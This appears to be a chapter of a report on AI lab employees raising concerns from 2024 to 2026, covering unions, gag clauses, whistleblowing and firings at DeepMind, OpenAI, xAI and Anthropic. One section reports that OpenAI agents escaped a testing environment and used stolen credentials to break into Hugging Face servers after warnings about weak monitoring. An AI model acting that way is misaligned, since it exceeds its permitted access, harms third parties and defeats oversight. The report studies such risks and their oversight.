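### The union drive

About a week after the Google deal became public, DeepMind staff in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) described the request as a bid to form the first union at a leading AI lab. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98 per cent supported the bid, but the result doesn't show how popular the union was among all staff.

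The organisers wanted the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. They also asked Google to restore its 2018 promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. The first demand commits members to a position on two governments, but someone with no view on either could support the others out of concern about an unsafe release.

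DeepMind refused to recognise the union voluntarily on 20 May and offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). By 1 December a vote was approaching. If a majority backed the union, it could negotiate for about 1,200 people. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) interviewed two union supporters, who would speak only anonymously. They hoped for a turnout of more than half.

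According to employees, DeepMind's legal argument was that staff could bargain over things like hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts or technologies they worked on. Under that argument, military work would be outside formal bargaining even if the union won, and the company would not have to call the subject political to exclude it. The same limit could apply to an engineer who wanted to refuse work on an unsafe model.

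The union's supporters think they have leverage because DeepMind would find its researchers hard to replace. Current and former employees had told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position since the Maven protests. Both claims could be true, since a scarce AI researcher may have more bargaining power than most of Google's other workers. One researcher told Fortune that staff had never had much direct power over projects like Maven and had succeeded by making them too burdensome to continue.

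After resigning, Liguori, who had taken part in the union drive, made public a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. Staff warned that the clause could silence warnings about AI risks as well as criticism of the company, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November a Google executive told UK employees that the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. Google also said it would ease the terms for new hires, and by December it was considering amending existing contracts. Within weeks, public pressure had won staff more freedom to talk about the military contracts, which remained in force.

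## Disputes over safety concerns that were not called political, 2024 to 2026

Before DeepMind imposed its lifetime ban on disparaging the company, OpenAI had a similar one. The former employees who fought OpenAI's ban in 2024 mostly worried about losing control of very capable AI, a concern few people would call political. This makes them a useful comparison with people who objected to wars and immigration raids. If both groups met the same obstacles, a norm against politics can't be the whole reason AI staff keep quiet or go unanswered.

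### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April, refused to sign. According to The New York Times, he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

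Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat, some with his signature. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) noted that Altman had to abandon the policy. OpenAI released most former employees from their promise.

The agreement would have cost Kokotajlo the same sum whether he criticised OpenAI's safety research or a military contract. It therefore kept people quiet in public on every subject, as one would expect of confidentiality. It could also have left current staff worse informed, since former colleagues could not safely explain why they had left.

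Companies sometimes enforce such promises. The Future of Life Institute describes the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook. A British member of parliament said she faced a $50,000 fine for each breach of an order that Meta had obtained to stop her from disparaging the company. Meta replied that she had signed the agreement voluntarily.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

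In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half of them withheld their names. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* (2024) reprinted the text. The signatories asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing critics by withholding money they have earned
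- give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation
- support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff can speak publicly about risks as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

The signatories listed inequality and manipulation as risks, along with loss of control. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect too little because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks are not yet regulated. An engineer who objects to surveillance under an "all lawful use" contract has the same problem. People worried about escaping models therefore had good reason to ask for the same protections as people worried about governments.

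OpenAI told Axios that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. The first two demands have since been partly met. Anthropic renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. California's SB 53 later required large developers to offer an anonymous channel. The last demand has made the least progress, as OpenAI still treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

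### Safety researchers who left OpenAI

By then, some of the people who worked on catastrophic risks had stopped trying to change OpenAI from inside. Kokotajlo estimated that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work) and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures were not coordinated and described "people sort of individually giving up". His description fits a sense of futility better than fear, though he could not speak for everyone who had left.

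Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people, resigned that May. He said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), Leike also said that OpenAI had deprived the team of resources and broken its public promise to provide computing power. According to one press report quoted in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, the company had promised the team 20 per cent of its total computing power.

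Leike did not have to persuade anyone that his concern was a work matter, because OpenAI had hired a team to pursue it and publicly promised the team resources. If his account is right, the trouble came only at the last stage, when the team had to compete with products for computing power. Ethics staff at other companies described having similar trouble when they tried to delay a launch.

Kokotajlo also complained of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo added that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company. Pressure to keep to those views could silence someone as effectively as a belief that politics doesn't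 belong at work, and here it would have discouraged people from raising concerns about catastrophic risk.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* (2024) attributed the story to The Information and mentioned an internal power struggle.

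Aschenbrenner later gave his own account in a podcast interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) summarised in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets from spies, especially those of the Chinese Communist Party, and had shared it with the board after a serious security incident. He said human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

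According to the same post, the main official reason for his dismissal was that he had shared a different document with outside researchers six months earlier. But he said he was also told that the security memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, his case comes closer than any other at OpenAI to an apolitical norm stopping a catastrophic-risk concern. Preventing model theft is a technical problem, but he named a foreign government in his memo, and a manager considered it prejudiced. He might have avoided that reaction by writing about "state-backed attackers", though the board would then have learned less about whom to guard against. Almost all the evidence for this case is his own account. Managers may also have been angry mainly because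 he went to the board, which would have broken an unwritten rule against bypassing them.

### Research on jobs

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as evidence about the jobs it might replace. At least two employees had reportedly quit over the issue, including Tom Cunningham, a data scientist who moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Cunningham told colleagues in a parting message that the economics team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm.

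OpenAI told WIRED that the team did rigorous work on AI's economic effects, including possible disruption. A senior executive had also argued in an internal message that OpenAI should discuss hard subjects but, as a company that puts AI into the world, should also help to solve the problems. That ambition is reasonable, and it silences researchers only if they have to wait for a solution before they publish a problem. Such a requirement would resemble a belief common at the corporation Detert and Edmondson studied, that nobody should raise a problem without a solution.

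The team's chief economist reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who is known for political damage control. Gizmodo cites this alongside one of the team's published findings, that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The reporting line doesn't prove that anyone suppressed a result. If someone did, the likely motive was to protect OpenAI's political and public standing, and a rule against employees discussing politics would not have prevented it.

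OpenAI's limits on publishing had drawn complaints before. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, left in 2024 and said the limits had "become too much". He attributed this to OpenAI's prominence, which meant that people reviewed its output from many different angles. Reviewers with ordinary worries about accuracy, law and publicity could together have stopped a paper even if none of them particularly wanted to hide it.

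### Adult content and employees' faces

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who led its product policy team. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She worried about harm to users and doubted that OpenAI could keep such content away from teenagers or reliably block material that exploited children. According to the Journal, OpenAI told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She denied the allegation. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

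The timing alone can't show why OpenAI dismissed her, and the evidence about the alleged discrimination is not public. Colleagues who knew only that she had opposed the product and then lost her job could have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that opposing a product could get them fired.

Employees at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, objected to a project that used their faces. The Future of Life Institute describes documents leaked in July 2025 about "Project Skippy", for which xAI asked more than 200 employees to record videos of themselves to teach Grok to recognise emotions. The consent forms gave xAI "perpetual" rights to the data, and anonymous insiders feared that it might misuse their likenesses. Neither Musk nor xAI had responded publicly by late 2025. xAI's whistleblowing policy covered only breaches of law, so employees who thought the project was lawful but unwise may have had no official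 channel for saying so.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

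Two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The New York Times reported this exchange, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

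Few concerns could be less political. The employees reported a technical fault in the company's own tests to people who could fix it. If the report is accurate, they were told that speed mattered more, and a serious incident followed.

Later evidence suggests that better monitoring might have helped. In October, OpenAI said that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of the incident. A replay is an easier test than a live incident, because the people who built the monitors already knew roughly what had gone wrong. Still, the result gives some support to the two employees.

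### The researchers OpenAI fired in October

After the breach, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. The auditors had six days. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that OpenAI had set the terms of the investigation and allowed access to data on only one week of the agents' activity. METR's report came out in late August.

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A week later they published a letter addressed to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026), they describe their work as follows:

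- Korbak studied whether people can still follow a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, and looked for the cause of a decline in this ability in models of the GPT-6 Astra class. He was also METR's technical contact for the investigation.
- Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and took part in the investigation. He was also seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable.
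- Wang co-led work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up.

All three had helped to start a 2025 position paper that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote that paper and later publicly warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reported. The researchers were therefore raising a concern that the company's chief scientist shared.

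The table gives each person's account of why OpenAI fired them. It draws on their letter and on social media posts quoted in Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
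| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups, which implied that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues also denied being the source of a September article in The Information about Astra's design, and said the article had damaged their own work. They had heard a rumour that they had shared a memo written for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this with them.

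### What OpenAI says

OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

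The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". The same leader also wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep outside auditors, keep models' reasoning readable and let safety staff talk openly with outside experts.

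OpenAI can fairly point out that an employer may agree with someone's cause and still dismiss them for breaking a security rule. A lab that fears theft of its models also has reason to enforce such rules strictly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) noted that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. The report does not connect the three researchers with the engineer, but the arrest could have made managers less forgiving.

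### What has come out since

By late October, press reports had described an inspection of the researchers' personal phones. OpenAI reportedly found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. According to Free Press Journal, the company suspected them of leaking model designs. People who leak secrets use disappearing messages, but so do people who prefer not to keep old conversations, and the setting may have erased any messages that would have shown whether the researchers were leaking.

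On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. Constantin reported that they also asked OpenAI to maintain a pause on training and testing its most capable models until it had independent oversight.

Some of the disputed facts would be easy to check with OpenAI's records. Wang's request to remove her email access should have left a dated ticket, and a log should record how many of the executive's emails she opened. Balesni's managers would know whether he had asked them before sharing documents. The company could publish the rules on outside contacts that applied in the summer and say whether it disciplined other people who did the same things. Until it releases some of this information, outsiders have little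 basis for choosing between the accounts.

The law may not help the researchers much even if their account is right. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety groups, and withheld judgement on whether the firings were right. California's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena the week the firings were reported. An employee who gave that office evidence of lawbreaking would have had much stronger legal protection than one who gave it to an auditor.

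The "Right to Warn" signatories wanted to close roughly this gap in 2024, except that here OpenAI had itself brought in METR and Redwood. Labs increasingly rely on outside auditors, who need to speak to the staff who understand the systems. If those staff hold back because they can't tell which conversations are allowed, the auditors will find fewer problems and the lab may look safer.

Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at OpenAI was now "left guessing where the line is". If so, an unclear secrecy rule could lead safety researchers to avoid some conversations the company permits, much as an unclear rule about politics does with engineers worried about surveillance. Staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct, because they still don't know what the three did. Google also relied on secrecy rules when it fired activist engineers and Margaret Mitchell, so this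 ground for dismissal is not limited to either kind of concern.

### A petition that two labs endorsed

Staff concerned about catastrophic risk have also had successes. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, 1,224 employees of leading AI labs signed an open letter about being able to slow the development of the most advanced AI. According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter by the next day. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

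About as many Google employees had signed that February's petition against work for the immigration agencies, and a week later Google's leaders had not acknowledged it. The contrast is consistent with companies finding catastrophic-risk concerns easier to accept, but the companies and the demands also differed. Google would have had to give up existing customers, whereas a lab could endorse slowing down without stopping anything that day, and might welcome a slowdown that also bound its competitors. A fairer comparison would need a petition about catastrophic risk that asked one company to give up revenue immediately.

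Endorsing a petition is also easier for a company than acting on an individual warning. The company that endorsed the July letter also employed the executives who reportedly told two employees that testing had to move fast. Staff deciding whether to report a dangerous test result may learn more from how managers treated the last person who reported one than from the endorsement.

### Open argument at Anthropic

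Anthropic has a reputation for letting staff argue with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but part of the evidence comes from Amodei himself. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spoke to the company every two weeks about a short document he had written, took questions, and responded to employees in an internal Slack channel. If this is accurate, engineers at Anthropic can regularly challenge him.

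Amodei has an interest in making his company sound open, and a chief executive can answer every question without changing any decision. Google's founders also took questions at weekly meetings, but senior engineers' objections to Project Maven failed until thousands of colleagues joined them. Better evidence would be a list of decisions Anthropic reversed after staff objected, or interviews with employees who lost an argument with Amodei and stayed.

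The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported whistleblower or retaliation cases at Anthropic or OpenAI in the second half of 2025, and none at all at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. As with a low count of drug errors in Edmondson's hospitals, a clean record could mean that there were few problems or that staff did not report them.

Anthropic also lost a researcher, who resigned in 2026 and issued dire warnings about where AI was heading. NPR reported that the Hugging Face hack had contributed to the decision. The resignation is weak evidence against Anthropic's internal debate, because the hack happened at a competitor and no discussion at Anthropic could have prevented it.

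### The disputes compared

The table lists only disputes that became public, usually because someone left the company or leaked information. The press rarely reports concerns that staff raised and managers fixed, so the table doesn't show how often these companies act on staff concerns.

| Dispute | Type of concern | Company's stated ground or reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Any criticism of the company, including over catastrophic risk | Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity | OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff |
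| Aschenbrenner's memo, 2024 | Catastrophic risk (theft of models by a foreign government) | A leaked document; his concerns were not the cause | Dismissed |
| Leike's complaint about resources, 2024 | Catastrophic risk | Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it | Resigned |
| Economic research at OpenAI, 2025 | Effects on jobs | The team does rigorous work, including on disruption | At least two people reportedly quit |
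| Project Skippy at xAI, 2025 | Misuse of employees' own data | No public response by late 2025 | Documents leaked |
| Beiermeister and "adult mode", 2026 | Harm to users, especially children | Sex discrimination, which she denies; no link to issues she raised | Dismissed |
| Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Catastrophic risk (loss of control) | Tests had to move fast, according to press reports | Agents later broke into Hugging Face |
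| Korbak, Balesni and Wang at OpenAI, 2026 | Catastrophic risk (unreadable reasoning, outside audits) | Breaches of rules on sensitive information, which they dispute | Dismissed; members of Congress asked for an explanation |
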